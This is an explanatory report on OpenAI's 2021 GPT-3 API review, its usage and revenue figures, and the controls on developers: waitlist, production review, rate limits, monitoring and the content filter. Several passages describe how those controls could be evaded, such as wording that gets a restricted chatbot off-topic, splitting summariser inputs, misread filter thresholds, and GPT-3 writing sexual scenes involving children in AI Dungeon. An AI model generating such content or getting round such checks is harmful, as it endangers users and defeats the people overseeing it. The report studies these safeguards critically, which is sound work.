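# OpenAI's nine-month review of the GPT-3 API (March 2021)

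## What OpenAI reported and how to read the figures

On 25 March 2021, OpenAI published *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps*, a short review of its first commercial product, an online service that let outside developers build software on its language model GPT-3. The review reports that nine months after launch, more than 300 applications were using GPT-3, tens of thousands of developers were building on the service, and OpenAI was generating an average of 4.5 billion words a day.

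### GPT-3 and the API

A language model is a program that predicts how a piece of text continues. OpenAI makes one by running it over a very large amount of text and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights or parameters, to improve its predictions. GPT-3, which OpenAI unveiled in May 2020, has 175 billion weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and the computers to run them can use or alter the model without its maker's involvement.

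GPT-3 takes in and produces text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones and average about three quarters of an English word. The user supplies opening text, called the prompt, and the model repeatedly adds a likely next token to the end.

GPT-3 was commercially interesting because developers could set its task through the prompt. Suppose a developer writes out three customer complaints, each followed by a one-line summary, and then a fourth complaint with no summary. The most likely continuation is a summary of the fourth, so the developer has a summarising tool without having trained a model. Other examples in the prompt would produce a translator or a quiz writer, though the results depend a good deal on how hard the task is.

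OpenAI (2020) announced the service on 11 June 2020 as the "OpenAI API". An API, or application programming interface, lets one program use another. A developer's program sends a prompt to OpenAI's servers, where the model runs and returns text, and the weights stay with OpenAI. The company opened the API as a private beta, so anyone who wanted to use it had to request access and wait for approval. Early partners included the search company Algolia, the study-tool maker Quizlet and the discussion site Reddit.

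The API also offered smaller models than GPT-3, and these matter a lot in calculations involving money. When OpenAI (2020) announced in September that it was licensing GPT-3 to Microsoft, it described the 175-billion-parameter model as the most powerful of several behind the API.

### The post from top to bottom

After the headline figures come three customers, each with a quotation from an executive.

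Viable, a start-up, used GPT-3 to summarise customer feedback from surveys, help-desk tickets, chat logs and reviews. A client could ask what was frustrating people about the checkout and get a one- or two-sentence answer. The post's sample answer, about a checkout page that loads too slowly, illustrates what Viable "might" return. Fable Studio used GPT-3 to write dialogue for Lucy, the heroine of its virtual-reality version of Neil Gaiman and Dave McKean's *Wolves in the Walls*, so that people could talk with her. Lucy made a guest appearance at the 2021 Sundance film festival. Algolia built GPT-3 into a search product, Algolia Answers. Of the three entries, only Algolia's includes a test result.

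Next, OpenAI lists improvements to the platform, including three endpoints, which are addresses within the API that each do one job. The search endpoint finds relevant items in a large set of documents. The Answers endpoint searches a developer's documents for passages that bear on a question, adds them to the prompt, and has GPT-3 complete it. The Classifications endpoint similarly finds the labelled examples closest to a new item and adds them to the prompt. OpenAI claims that Classifications often matches the best models trained specially for a task, but gives no benchmark. The improvements also include a library of starter prompts.

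Safety is the fourth of five points in this list, between the search endpoint and the prompt library. OpenAI covers it in six sentences, which mention application reviews, requirements on developers, monitoring, red teaming and a content filter.

OpenAI says the majority of its developers are in "North America, Europe, Asia, and Australia", which is too broad to tell readers much. More usefully, it reports that many of them had no traditional background in AI or software engineering, and that for several the API was their first experience of programming. The post closes with a call for new applications in productivity, healthcare and biotechnology, climate and energy, and education. OpenAI does not say whether a healthcare product would face stricter checks than a grammar corrector.

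OpenAI published this post as a product announcement, under "Product". The company chose the figures and the customers, and no outsider audited either. OpenAI doesn't report how many access requests it refused, how many applications it rejected or later shut down, what incidents it dealt with, how much revenue it earned, or how traffic was divided among applications, all of which would help a reader judge how the nine months went. It does state that it reviews every application and approves only responsible ones for production, so it presumably rejected some. It also doesn't mention AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on GPT-3.

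### Applications, developers and access requests

OpenAI used the word "application" for two different things. The "tens of thousands of applications" it reported in September 2020 were requests for access to the API, while the 300 applications it reported in March 2021 were products that used the API. The difference between the two figures therefore doesn't show that usage fell.

The 300 are probably products that had passed OpenAI's production review and gone live, since OpenAI describes them as delivering features and says that it approves applications before production. But OpenAI does not say exactly what it counted or how many end users any of the products had. Each product counts once, regardless of how many customers it has.

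"Tens of thousands of developers" is even less precise. It could mean people with an account, people who had tried the API once, or people who used it that month. Taken literally, it means between 20,000 and 99,000 developers, or one application for every 65 to 330 of them. Many people were experimenting and some teams had several members, so the low ratio is not damning. But the developer figure reflects curiosity at least as much as adoption, so the number of applications is better evidence that anyone had found a use for the model.

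### What 4.5 billion words a day amounts to

The daily volume of 4.5 billion words is about 52,000 words a second. *OpenAI Drops GPT-3 API Prices As Enterprise Adoption Rises*, an article on the trade site Voicebot, uses a conversion of 750 words to 1,000 tokens. At that rate, the daily volume is 6 billion tokens, or about 4.2 million a minute.

Dividing by 300 gives 15 million words a day for the average application. This is an upper limit, because there were more than 300 applications and some of the output went to developers who were still testing. Some may also have gone to OpenAI, which said at launch that many of its own teams were using the API. The average also doesn't show how output was distributed among applications, and five of them could have produced nine tenths of the words.

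The number of words generated is in any case an imperfect measure of use, because some products generate much more text than others. A storytelling product generates text constantly. Viable, however, had GPT-3 process thousands of reviews to produce a paragraph, and a search product may return an extract that a journalist wrote years ago. Applications like these could be heavily used and valuable but add little to the total.

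### What the words were worth

OpenAI published no revenue figure with the review, but it charged by the token, so revenue can be roughly estimated from the volume. The service had four main models, Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci, in rising order of size and price. Davinci is the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. *The OpenAI API is now more affordable* (Angela, 2022), a post on OpenAI's developer forum, lists the prices in force up to 1 September 2022 beside the new, lower ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI cuts prices for GPT-3 by two thirds* reports that the cut came after almost two years, so the old prices should hold for March 2021.

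| Model | Price per 1,000 tokens | Revenue a day if it generated every word | The same over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davinci | $0.06 | $360,000 | $131 million |
| Curie | $0.006 | $36,000 | $13 million |
| Babbage | $0.0012 | $7,200 | $2.6 million |
| Ada | $0.0008 | $4,800 | $1.8 million |

The range is a factor of 75, and all of it comes from one thing OpenAI left out, the mix of models.

Two further assumptions affect the sums in the table. OpenAI billed for the prompt as well as the output, according to Mavrolert's *What is a token?*, which looks like a copy of the company's old billing FAQ, but the 4.5 billion counts only output. If a typical request carried three tokens of prompt for every token generated, every sum would quadruple. Discounts and free use would lower the sums. The first paid plans, which The Next Web's *OpenAI reveals the pricing plans for its API* reported for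 October 2020, cost $100 a month for 2 million tokens or $400 for 10 million, plus 6 to 8 cents per 1,000 beyond that. The larger plan comes to 4 cents per 1,000 tokens. At that price, the whole volume would have brought in $240,000 a day.

Reported revenue narrows this down. Reuters' *OpenAI on track to generate more than $1 billion revenue* cites a report by the technology news site The Information that OpenAI took in $28 million in 2022. Telangana Today, an Indian newspaper, gives a less reliable figure of $34 million for 2021. The two figures are probably not both right, because that would mean revenue fell while the business was growing. Neither comes from published accounts, but they agree on the order of magnitude.

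Spread over a year of traffic at the March 2021 level, $28 million is about 1.3 cents per 1,000 generated tokens, and $34 million is about 1.6 cents. Davinci cost 6 cents. Even if all the other words came from Ada, the cheapest model, Davinci at full price could have produced no more than about a quarter of the total. That share would be lower if customers were also billed for prompts, if traffic grew after March, or if some of the income came from sources other than the API. So most of the 4.5 billion words either came from the smaller models or were sold at a steep discount or possibly given away. Although OpenAI's headline is about GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model that readers associate with that name almost certainly wasn't writing all 52,000 words a second, or at least not for paying customers.

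Viable, one of the showcased companies, fits the pattern. Its staff wrote in a later post, *Why we chose GPT-3 embeddings for the clustering behind our feedback reports*, that they ran the Curie version of GPT-3 in production for this clustering.

The API's traffic in March 2021 was tiny by later standards. On 31 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) reported that its APIs were processing more than 15 billion tokens a minute, about 3,600 times the 4.2 million of March 2021. This comparison somewhat overstates the growth, because OpenAI now counts tokens its APIs "process", which presumably includes prompts, whereas in 2021 it counted words generated. If output were a tenth of what the APIs process, the multiple would be 360. *Building abundant intelligence* reports that OpenAI's models reach more than a billion active users and two million businesses, measures the 2021 post did not use.

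### Algolia's test

The post gives figures for only one performance claim, which is about Algolia Answers. OpenAI writes that Algolia tested GPT-3 on 2.1 million news articles and saw "91% precision or better". OpenAI also reports that Algolia could accurately answer complex questions four times more often with GPT-3 than with BERT, a much smaller language model that Google released in 2018 and that search engineers used widely.

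Precision is the share of returned answers that are right, so questions that get no answer don't count against it. Algolia Answers could decline to answer. According to Algolia's documentation, each answer has a confidence score, and customers can set a threshold below which the system drops the result. If a tester set a high threshold and asked 1,000 questions, the system might answer 100 and get 91 right. Its precision would be 91%, but only about 9% of the questions would have received a correct answer. The published figure is also consistent with a system that answered nearly every question and was right nine times in ten, which would have been remarkable in 2020.

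The comparison with BERT has the same problem, because it gives a ratio without the underlying percentages. It could mean 80% against 20%, or 8% against 2%. If GPT-3 did four times as well, BERT answered at most a quarter of the questions correctly. BERT may have scored that low because the questions were hard, because Algolia had not trained its copy of BERT for the task, or because Algolia had picked out as "complex" the kind of question on which BERT fails.

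Algolia searched 2.1 million articles, but OpenAI does not give the number of questions, which determines how far to trust a percentage. Checking the result would also require the questions and their source, the rule for calling one complex, the person or program that judged the answers, the threshold, the version of BERT and any training it had, the GPT-3 model used, and what Algolia's own software contributed. In *Bringing AI to media to delight audiences*, Algolia tells publishers that Answers combines its existing text ranking with machine learning "including technology from OpenAI". If BERT was tested without that ranking, the test compared two products rather than two models.

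Algolia's launch announcement for Answers contains no test figures, but it includes the endorsement that OpenAI printed in March 2021, in which a product manager at the Australian broadcaster ABC praises the results for questions such as "Why does a volcano erupt?" Algolia published the endorsement as the product was entering a closed beta, in October 2020 according to Gilbane's *Algolia launches self-learning search platform* (2020). It was therefore about five months old when OpenAI used it, and came from the first days of a trial. I would treat the 91% as a vendor's claim about a partner's product. It is probably true of some test, but it doesn't show how well GPT-3 answered questions.

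### What became of the products

In September 2021 Viable announced $3.9 million in funding and described itself as the first analytics start-up to use GPT-3. Its chief executive, Daniel Erickson, said in VentureBeat's *Viable is quantifying qualitative customer feedback with AI* that the company had fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained it further on Viable's own examples) to stop it from swearing and from inventing things that customers had never said. The March 2021 post mentions neither problem. Viable later moved to GPT-4, according to another OpenAI customer story. A start-up database entry, Motherbase's *Viable*, now lists the company's website as disabled or for sale, so the company may have closed.

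Algolia Answers seems never to have become a general product. Algolia's documentation described it as in "limited release", with a form for requesting access. The documentation's changelog, which runs to August 2025, records neither a full release nor a withdrawal. This is weak evidence, because the changelog also omits NeuralSearch, a search product that Algolia launched with some publicity in May 2023. NeuralSearch does much of what Answers was meant to do, matching meaning as well as keywords, and uses Algolia's own method for compressing the numerical representations of text.

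In June 2022 OpenAI announced that it would retire the Answers, Classifications and Search endpoints, and it shut them down on 3 December 2022, about twenty months after presenting them as new. OpenAI said in *Answers, Classification, Search Endpoint Deprecation* that newer methods did these jobs better. It steered developers towards embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so that a program can find related passages by comparing the lists. Developers could still fetch relevant passages and put them into the prompt, as the Answers endpoint had done, but they now had to build this themselves, and one of them complained on the forum about having to learn Python first. OpenAI shut down the original Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci models on 4 January 2024, according to its *Deprecations* page.

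Developers who built on the API accepted that they would depend on OpenAI's timetable for changes. The products in the 2021 showcase relied on components that OpenAI replaced within three years.

### Whether to publish such figures at all

In *How should OpenAI communicate about the commercial performances of the GPT-3 API?*, a user of LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in the dangers of advanced AI, asks whether OpenAI should present the API as a success, present it as a failure, or keep quiet. The review does not address this question. The user worries that a display of success encourages competitors to put more money into training large models. That would make a cheerful blog post a drawback for people who think the field is already moving faster than anyone can make it safe. The user calls this worry a "naive view" and leaves it open.

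By August 2022, a customer replying to OpenAI's price announcement wrote that competition had been "rampant", with much cheaper alternatives on the market. It is unclear whether the March 2021 figures helped attract these competitors. Rivals had been able to study GPT-3's design and abilities since May 2020, and the Microsoft licence had already shown that a very large company thought the model worth paying for. A careful rival who did the sums above in 2021, before any report of OpenAI's 2022 revenue, would have estimated annual revenue at anything from about $2 million to well over $100 million. That range is too wide to settle whether a large model was worth the expense. Investors who did not do the sums may have been more impressed, because "4.5 billion words per day" sounds like a booming business.

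The case for publishing the usage figures starts with OpenAI's promise, in the launch post, to share what it learned so that others could build better systems. Outsiders need to know the scale of use to judge a safeguard. If the API produced one seriously harmful passage per million words, then at 4.5 billion words a day that would be 4,500 such passages daily, far more than a small staff could read. A policymaker who knows that 300 products run on GPT-3 will make different decisions from one who thinks of it as a laboratory curiosity. Competitors could already learn about the model from the research paper, but withholding the figures would have kept everyone else from knowing how widely it was used.

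That argument is even stronger for publishing incident counts and rejection rates than for publishing application counts. Incident counts and rejection rates would also have given a competitor much less reason to start training a model.

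## How OpenAI controlled what developers could build

In March 2021, developers needed OpenAI's permission to use the GPT-3 API and separate permission to release a product built with it to the public. OpenAI attached conditions to the second permission and monitored the product after release. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) shows that the company added "detailed case-by-case requirements" to its rules on 12 March, thirteen days before it published its nine-month review.

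### The waitlist

Developers who wanted access sent OpenAI a request describing their intended use and joined a waitlist. OpenAI had said at launch that it would let people in gradually because it could not foresee every consequence of the technology. A waitlist limits how many people can misuse a model before its maker has learned what misuse looks like. It also makes bans more effective, because a spammer who loses an account can't immediately open another.

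The waitlist delayed honest developers but was a weak check on what people meant to build. *What it takes to build a product with OpenAI GPT-3*, a developer's undated guide, advises readers to apply early with even a very rough idea, because the eventual product need not match the one in the request. An applicant planning a spam business could therefore have described a study aid instead.

### Production review

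Once admitted, a developer could experiment freely before seeking approval to launch. *Exploring GPT-3*, a manual for developers (Tingiris, 2021), explains that OpenAI had to approve every application before it went live. An application was live once it served the API's output to more than five people, including colleagues, even in a private test. According to Tingiris, OpenAI could revoke the API key of anyone who launched without approval, and could bar the account permanently.

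In the FAQ to its launch post, OpenAI listed five questions that its reviewers asked:

1. Does OpenAI currently support this use?
2. How open-ended is the application?
3. How risky is it?
4. How does the developer plan to deal with misuse?
5. Who are the end users?

OpenAI's decision depended heavily on how open-ended an application was. An open-ended application lets people easily generate large amounts of text on any subject, from any prompt. This gives them nearly the same access as the API itself, so a person whom OpenAI had turned away could use the application to write propaganda. A constrained application does only one job, and OpenAI suggested constraints such as limits on topics, on the length of inputs and outputs, and on who could use the product.

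*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022), a chapter on releasing AI systems under controls, gives the example of a chatbot. OpenAI did not want developers to build one that would talk about anything, but its documentation suggested that a chatbot restricted to mathematics would probably be acceptable. The developer could impose the restriction through the prompt. Shevlane's sample prompt contains two mathematical questions with their answers, then a question about the 1996 US presidential election, answered with an apology that the chatbot only discusses mathematics. The user's question goes at the end. GPT-3 tends to continue a pattern, so another question about politics should get the same apology, but a user who found the right wording might still get GPT-3 to talk about the election.

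OpenAI sorted uses into three classes. In Shevlane's examples, it considered extracting keywords from a passage generally safe, disallowed spam, and judged writing social media posts case by case. Tingiris writes that OpenAI would almost always approve a use such as the book's sample product, which answers questions only from a file that the developer supplies. The developer's guide also lists medical advice, legal advice and political text as disallowed. When Harish asked on a forum whether an application must mention GPT-3, a reply quoted another disallowed use, making users believe that a human wrote the responses.

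The case-by-case rules could be very specific. *Confused with the use case guideline*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes one on summarisers, which OpenAI "sometimes" approved if they accepted at most 150 tokens of input (roughly 110 words) and used the content filter to exclude unsafe text. The limit probably existed because text pasted into a summariser becomes part of the prompt, and a longer input leaves more room for other instructions. The developer who started the thread asked whether the limit applied to a user's whole text or to each API call, and ended up thinking that four calls of 150 tokens might be acceptable, which would have made the limit much less restrictive. In another thread, a developer noticed that a user could upload a long document and have the Answers endpoint summarise it.

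To get approval, developers filled in a form in which OpenAI asked for the limits on input and output, the intended users, the measures against misuse, and a video of up to two minutes for each feature. The video had to show the application handling at least one irrelevant or inappropriate input. OpenAI typically replied within two business days with an approval, a refusal or a request for more information. In *Successful Pre-launch Review Request examples?*, jkane asked what reviewers wanted. An OpenAI employee replied that the review was mainly about safety, that a high-level summary was enough, and that the company tried to give feedback with refusals.

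Two days is quick, but developers had to build most of a product and film it before they knew whether OpenAI would approve it. One developer in the thread feared spending a long time on safety measures for something customers might not want. New features needed approval too, according to the developer's guide.

Production review could stop a harmful product before it had any users. However, reviewers judged each product by a description and a video that the developer had chosen. They could catch a careless design or an openly forbidden use, but would have had trouble catching a developer who lied or changed the prompt after approval.

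### Required measures

OpenAI wrote in the March 2021 review that developers had to put safety measures in place before launch, such as rate limits, "user verification and testing" and a human in the loop. This leaves unclear whether every application needed all of them. The developer's guide gives a longer list, including a way for users to report bad output and a notice that an AI wrote the text. But the OpenAI employee who answered jkane wrote that the questionnaire contained no requirements. OpenAI probably set different conditions for different products, as it did for summarisers.

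A rate limit caps how many requests a person can make in a given time. It targets harms that depend on volume, such as spam and astroturfing (faking a grass-roots campaign). A cap of 50 requests a day would stop a spammer who needs 50,000 but hardly affect someone drafting emails. It also irritates the heaviest users, who may be the best customers, and doesn't prevent a single threatening message.

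A spammer can get around the cap by opening many accounts. User verification makes that harder, since people have to log in and the developer can block them individually. However, some potential customers will leave when they see a login page, and spammers can easily get more email addresses. OpenAI did not explain what it meant by "testing".

A human in the loop can catch the model's mistakes, such as an invented fact or an insult, before anyone acts on them. But this checking costs money and makes some products impossible. Fable Studio's Lucy could not have held a natural conversation if an employee had needed to approve each line. The safeguard fails when the checker wants the harmful text, or stops reading carefully after approving five hundred good drafts in a row.

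### Monitoring and red teaming

Every prompt passed through OpenAI's servers, so the company could check how developers used the model after approval. Shevlane notes that OpenAI could in theory notice if a chatbot's prompts became more open-ended than the developer had promised. OpenAI could end access for harassment, intentional deception, radicalisation, astroturfing or spam. It could also end access if an application did too little to prevent misuse by its users, which made developers responsible for what their customers did.

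Monitoring reduces privacy, because the developer sends customers' text to another company that may inspect it. It also covers only what passes through the API, so a request for a cheerful hotel review looks the same whether it comes from a guest or from someone paid to write fakes. There was far too much output for people to read, so most monitoring must have been automatic or based on samples.

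OpenAI also red-teamed applications, trying to make them misbehave. This can expose faults that a developer's video would not show, but testers find only the faults they think to look for, and only in the version they test. The review doesn't report how many applications OpenAI tested or what it found.

### The content filter

The content filter was a language model separate from GPT-3, and it ran only when a developer's program called it. Harmful text therefore reached the application unless the developer had installed the filter and acted on its results. In its somewhat later *Sharing & Publication Policy*, OpenAI told users that they were dealing with "the raw model" and that the company did not filter out biased or negative responses. OpenAI required the filter for some products but exempted AI Dungeon.

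Tingiris tests the filter with the question "Are you religious?" The program sends the question with "Label:" on a line below it, and the filter continues the text with a single token, which is 0 for safe, 1 for sensitive or 2 for unsafe.

The filter also returned log-probabilities, which show how likely it considered each label. A log-probability is the natural logarithm of a probability. Certainty has a log-probability of 0, a probability of 50% is about −0.69, and 10% is about −2.30, so numbers closer to zero mean greater confidence. robgon-art (2021), in *Get warning level of text from GPT-3*, posted a copy of the standard code, which turned the filter's output into a final label as follows:

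1. If the filter returned 0 or 1, the program kept that label.
2. If the filter returned 2, the program kept it unless its log-probability was below −0.355, which corresponds to a probability of about 70.1%.
3. Below that threshold, the program used the likelier of 0 and 1. If the filter had supplied a log-probability for only one of them, the program used that one, and if for neither, it kept the 2.
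4. If the filter returned anything else, the program treated the text as a 2.

According to a comment in the code, the threshold was there to discard false positives, which are safe texts that the filter labels unsafe. For example, if the filter gave a text a 65% chance of being unsafe, 25% of being sensitive and 10% of being safe, the final label would still be 1 (sensitive).

That seems at odds with OpenAI's statement that it had set the filter to err on the side of caution and that this produced more false positives. The likely explanation is that the underlying model overestimated danger, so OpenAI could ignore its less confident warnings and still get many false positives.

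In the forum post *Content filter and logprobs labelling a bunch of animal names*, Osho described using GPT-3 to list animals. The output started with bee, mouse and duck but later included a remark about Japanese vocabulary. The content filter returned a 2 with a log-probability of −0.35437, which is a probability of 70.16%. The threshold was 70.12%, so the list counted as unsafe.

The first person to reply told Osho that the list was "good to go" because only numbers below −0.355 were a problem. This was backwards, which is an easy mistake to make with negative numbers. Osho pointed to the code, and someone later settled the question by converting the figures into percentages. A developer who followed the first reply would have published the texts that the filter rated most likely to be unsafe.

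Developers were also unsure what to do with a 1. In the thread *Content-Filter JS code*, where developers translate the code into JavaScript, one quotes the documentation's instruction to accept a 0 or 1 as the outcome and asks whether that means the program should continue. The first version posted there blocks only a 2.

The review gives no false-positive rate, which makes the filter hard to judge. Suppose 1% of outputs are unsafe, and the filter catches 95% of those but also flags 5% of safe outputs. Out of 10,000 outputs, it would flag 95 unsafe ones and 495 safe ones, so more than four in five warnings would be mistaken. If it flagged only 0.5% of safe outputs, about a third of warnings would be mistaken, and a developer who would otherwise switch the filter off might well keep it. In *How does the content filter work?*, Giada asked about the filter's methods and how often its results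 matched users' feedback. The reply repeated that the filter erred on the side of caution and promised more detail if it became available.

Even an accurate filter would have missed many of the harms that worried OpenAI. A contributor to the JavaScript thread describes unsafe text as profane, hateful, sexually explicit or harmful in how it portrays people, a definition that doesn't cover a politely written scam.

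### From advance approval to monitoring

On 18 November 2021 OpenAI (2021) ended the waitlist, citing progress with its safeguards. Developers in supported countries could now sign up and start building immediately, though they still needed approval to launch. The company published a list of banned content: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, adult content, political influence, spam, deception and malware. The ban on adult content covered even harmless erotica, because OpenAI's system could not reliably tell harmful material from acceptable material. The company said it hoped to allow some adult content as the filters improved.

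In *New and improved content moderation tooling* (August 2022), Markov, Zhang and colleagues introduced the Moderation endpoint, which OpenAI offered free for checking text from its own API. It detected sexual, hateful and violent content and the promotion of self-harm, whereas the old filter had given one general label. OpenAI published performance results in a technical paper and released the labelled dataset it had used for evaluation, so outsiders could compare the endpoint with other classifiers. The March review had not given them enough information to do this for the 2021 filter. In the paper, Markov and colleagues also list harassment among the things their system detects, but not political influence, spam, deception or malware. Whether a text is spam or political manipulation often depends on who sends it and to how many people, which a classifier can't detect from the words alone.

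OpenAI ended production review in two steps. On 25 October 2022, according to the changelog in its usage policies, it stopped making developers wait for approval. They still had to submit a form, but they could launch immediately if they followed the rules and sent an identifier for each end user with their requests. On 9 November, OpenAI dropped this registration requirement too. As recently as June, in published recommendations for companies that deploy language models, it had listed approval before launch as one way to enforce usage rules.

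OpenAI said in a notice, quoted in *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*, that monitoring would prevent misuse more effectively and cause developers less trouble at the start. Many people heard of the change only on 1 March 2023, when chief executive Sam Altman mentioned it in a tweet that Gizmodo (2023) reproduced. In *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*, published the same day, OpenAI attributed the change to better automated monitoring. A spokesperson added that OpenAI had approved the overwhelming majority of applications it vetted.

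OpenAI published no figures showing that monitoring worked better than review. It plausibly did, because monitoring is based on how people actually use a product, while reviewers had only the developer's description of it. The high approval rate may mean that few developers wanted to build anything harmful, in which case review mostly delayed harmless products. Or the prospect of review may have discouraged the worst ideas, in which case the high rate was a sign that review worked.

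OpenAI had also become more relaxed about what developers built. In 2021 it had been trying to keep open-ended chatbots off the API, but the first customer listed in the March 2023 announcement was Snap, whose chatbot, My AI, offered recommendations and wrote haiku for friends.

### The rules in late 2026

OpenAI now only recommends most of the measures it required in 2021. Its *Safety best practices* advises developers to red-team their applications, limit inputs and outputs, and have a person review output wherever possible. It also suggests making users log in, and notes that asking them for a credit card or identity card reduces risk further. Identifiers for end users, which OpenAI required for launch in late 2022, are now recommended but optional.

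OpenAI still limits traffic, but by organisation and project, so a developer who wants to limit individual users has to do so separately. According to OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors*, an organisation moves to a higher usage tier automatically as it buys more credit. In 2021, developers explained their product and its safeguards on a form before getting permission to serve the public.

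The moderation model now covers thirteen categories and accepts images as well as text. It returns a score between 0 and 1 for each category instead of a single label. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policies and not to block text automatically, since even a refusal can trigger a warning if it discusses something harmful. The categories include instructions for illegal acts, but still not spam, deception or political influence. OpenAI bans those in its usage policies and has to find them by other means.

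OpenAI still requires some human checks. Its policies that took effect in October 2025 prohibited automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as employment, credit and law enforcement without human review. They also required a licensed professional to be involved in tailored legal or medical advice.

OpenAI again requires advance approval for a few uses. Its *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) lists approval requirements for national security and law enforcement uses, and for intermediaries that provide access to its models. The rule on intermediaries resembles one from the GPT-3 period, when OpenAI prohibited applications that reproduced the API for people without their own keys. OpenAI also reviews plugins before listing them in its ChatGPT directory, but a developer who builds a separate product on the API can generally launch it without approval.

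## Where the safeguards fell short: AI Dungeon and OpenAI's 2022 review

OpenAI's March 2021 post describes its safeguards but mentions no case in which one failed. A month later the company was dealing with a serious failure in AI Dungeon, a game it had used to advertise the API.

### A game without the filter

In AI Dungeon, the player types an action and a language model writes what happens next. Latitude, a start-up in Utah, launched the game in December 2019 on an earlier OpenAI model that anyone could download. Latitude added GPT-3 in July 2020, when OpenAI gave it early access. According to Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021), OpenAI required most customers to use its filters against profanity, hate speech and sexual content, but exempted Latitude. Wired gives no reason for the exemption.

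The game's sexual content was publicly known early on. Within days of the 2019 launch, Latitude's co-founder Nick Walton wrote on Reddit that some players had sent him examples that left them "feeling deeply uncomfortable". In the game's early months, players also posted that it sometimes wrote children into sexual scenes. Latitude added an optional safe mode that blocked the model's suggestions if they contained certain words. Some players found that this improved the erotica because the model used euphemisms instead.

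In February 2021 Walton told Utah Business, a regional magazine, that Latitude was less interested in clamping down than in helping players avoid content they didn't want. The magazine's reporter had switched off safe mode and encountered graphic material in her first game.

### April 2021

OpenAI said that in April a new monitoring system revealed that some players were typing words that led the game to produce sexual stories involving children. OpenAI told Latitude to act immediately. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Wired in a statement that some moderation decisions are difficult, "but not this one".

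Latitude switched on a filter on 26 April without telling players, and explained it the next day. The filter blocked far more than Latitude intended. Players got warnings for mentioning an "8-year-old laptop". In Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica*, one player said the filter had stopped a character who was a mother from hugging her children goodbye. The filter also missed stories it should have caught, and players posted screenshots of them.

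Many players were angrier about human review. Latitude said its staff would check flagged stories, including private ones, and might read a player's other stories if the flag looked correct. Walton said this happened in "very few cases". But people had written these stories believing nobody else would see them. One player told Vice about using the game to work through childhood sexual abuse.

The game's rating on Google's app store fell from a high of 4.8 to 2.6. Within days, more than 6,000 people had joined the chat server of NovelAI, a rival still in development that used GPT-Neo, an open model outside OpenAI's control. Most of them may only have wanted privacy or a filter that worked. But anyone who wanted the forbidden stories could also move to NovelAI, where OpenAI could no longer monitor them.

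### What the 31% figure measures

The filter arrived just as players learned that their private stories had been exposed. On 18 April, a player had found a flaw that let anyone read every adventure on the site. The player downloaded several days' worth of adventures, told Latitude, and published the *AI Dungeon Public Disclosure Vulnerability Report* (2021) after Latitude fixed the flaw. In *2021 API Vulnerability*, Latitude confirms the breach and admits taking too long to disclose it.

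The download contained 343,000 adventures, which the player cut to 188,000 by removing duplicates and keeping at most five per person. The player analyzed only what people had typed, about 3.9 million inputs. An adventure counted as explicit if any of its inputs contained a word that the player considered exclusively sexual. By this test, 59,100 adventures, or 31.4%, were explicit. Adding words with both sexual and innocent meanings raised the share to 46.3%.

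An average adventure in the sample had about 21 inputs, and one matching word was enough to count it. So the figure measures how many stories touched on sex, and is a poor guide to how much of the writing was sexual. The player calls the percentages lower bounds because the word list was incomplete. But an insult or a joke could also trigger a match, and the report doesn't include the list, so it is hard to tell whether the percentages are too low or too high.

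A word match also can't separate erotica about adults, which Latitude allowed, from the stories that OpenAI objected to, because that would require knowing the characters' ages. The 31% therefore doesn't estimate how common the abusive stories were. It also doesn't show whether the sexual content came from users or the model, since the player left out everything the model wrote.

The number became less precise as people repeated it. Vice wrote that roughly half of the game's content was porn. Steven Adler, who led OpenAI's product safety team in spring 2021, wrote about the episode in a 2025 *New York Times* essay, which the Indian newspaper DT Next reprinted as *Moral hazard*. He says an analysis, probably this one, found that more than 30% of players' conversations were "explicitly lewd".

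### Latitude's version

AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, Latitude's later account, says that Latitude noticed in early 2021 that players were publishing stories of this kind and approached OpenAI about them. OpenAI then changed its content policy to prohibit them. Latitude agreed with the ban, but says it had to choose between building its own filter very quickly and adopting OpenAI's, which did not allow sex or fantasy violence. It feared that OpenAI would shut the game down if it did neither.

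The two accounts of the discovery can both be true. Latitude could have noticed the stories that players published, while OpenAI's system detected private ones. The accounts differ more on whether the stories already broke OpenAI's rules. Utah Business reported that they did, but Latitude says the rule came afterwards. OpenAI did not list sexual content among its examples of uses for which it would end access, which makes Latitude's version plausible, although no developer could have thought OpenAI would welcome such stories.

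Both companies had reasons to tell the story as they did. In OpenAI's version, its monitoring worked. Latitude wrote its version after changing its main supplier, while trying to win back players.

Latitude also says the model itself caused part of the problem. Players discovered unsafe text in the material Latitude had used to fine-tune GPT-3 for the game. Latitude removed the text and trained a new model, but then found that OpenAI's base model "also contained unsafe data", so the game kept producing unsafe passages. Some players lost their accounts over text they had not written. Adler's essay supports part of this, since he writes that the sexual scenes were sometimes started by users and sometimes by the AI.

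The attempt to fix the problem caused another leak. In late May 2021, someone posted roughly 100 excerpts from players' stories to 4chan, an anonymous message board. AI Dungeon's *Taskup Data Incident* traces them to a contractor labelling text to help OpenAI detect sexual content involving children. OpenAI had passed the stories to a labelling vendor, which used a company called Taskup. Latitude says it neither knew of this nor permitted it. OpenAI stopped sending samples to the vendor. Latitude told its players late, partly on legal advice and partly because OpenAI had to approve its communications. Latitude ended its own manual moderation in August.

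### Which safeguards worked

OpenAI's review process failed with AI Dungeon. Reviewers were supposed to worry most about open-ended products, and AI Dungeon, which would continue any story, was about as open-ended as a product can be. OpenAI may have formally approved the game or let it through as an early partner. Either way, it was live and in OpenAI's marketing for nine months before the company intervened.

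OpenAI had exempted AI Dungeon, the product that most obviously needed some kind of filter, from its content filter. A narrower filter, built before launch and tested on real adventures, would have been better. Latitude had to build one in a hurry after launch.

The measures OpenAI required of developers were poorly suited to this misuse. The person who read all the output was the player who had asked for it, so human review offered little protection. Rate limits would not have helped much either, since a single story was enough to cause the problem.

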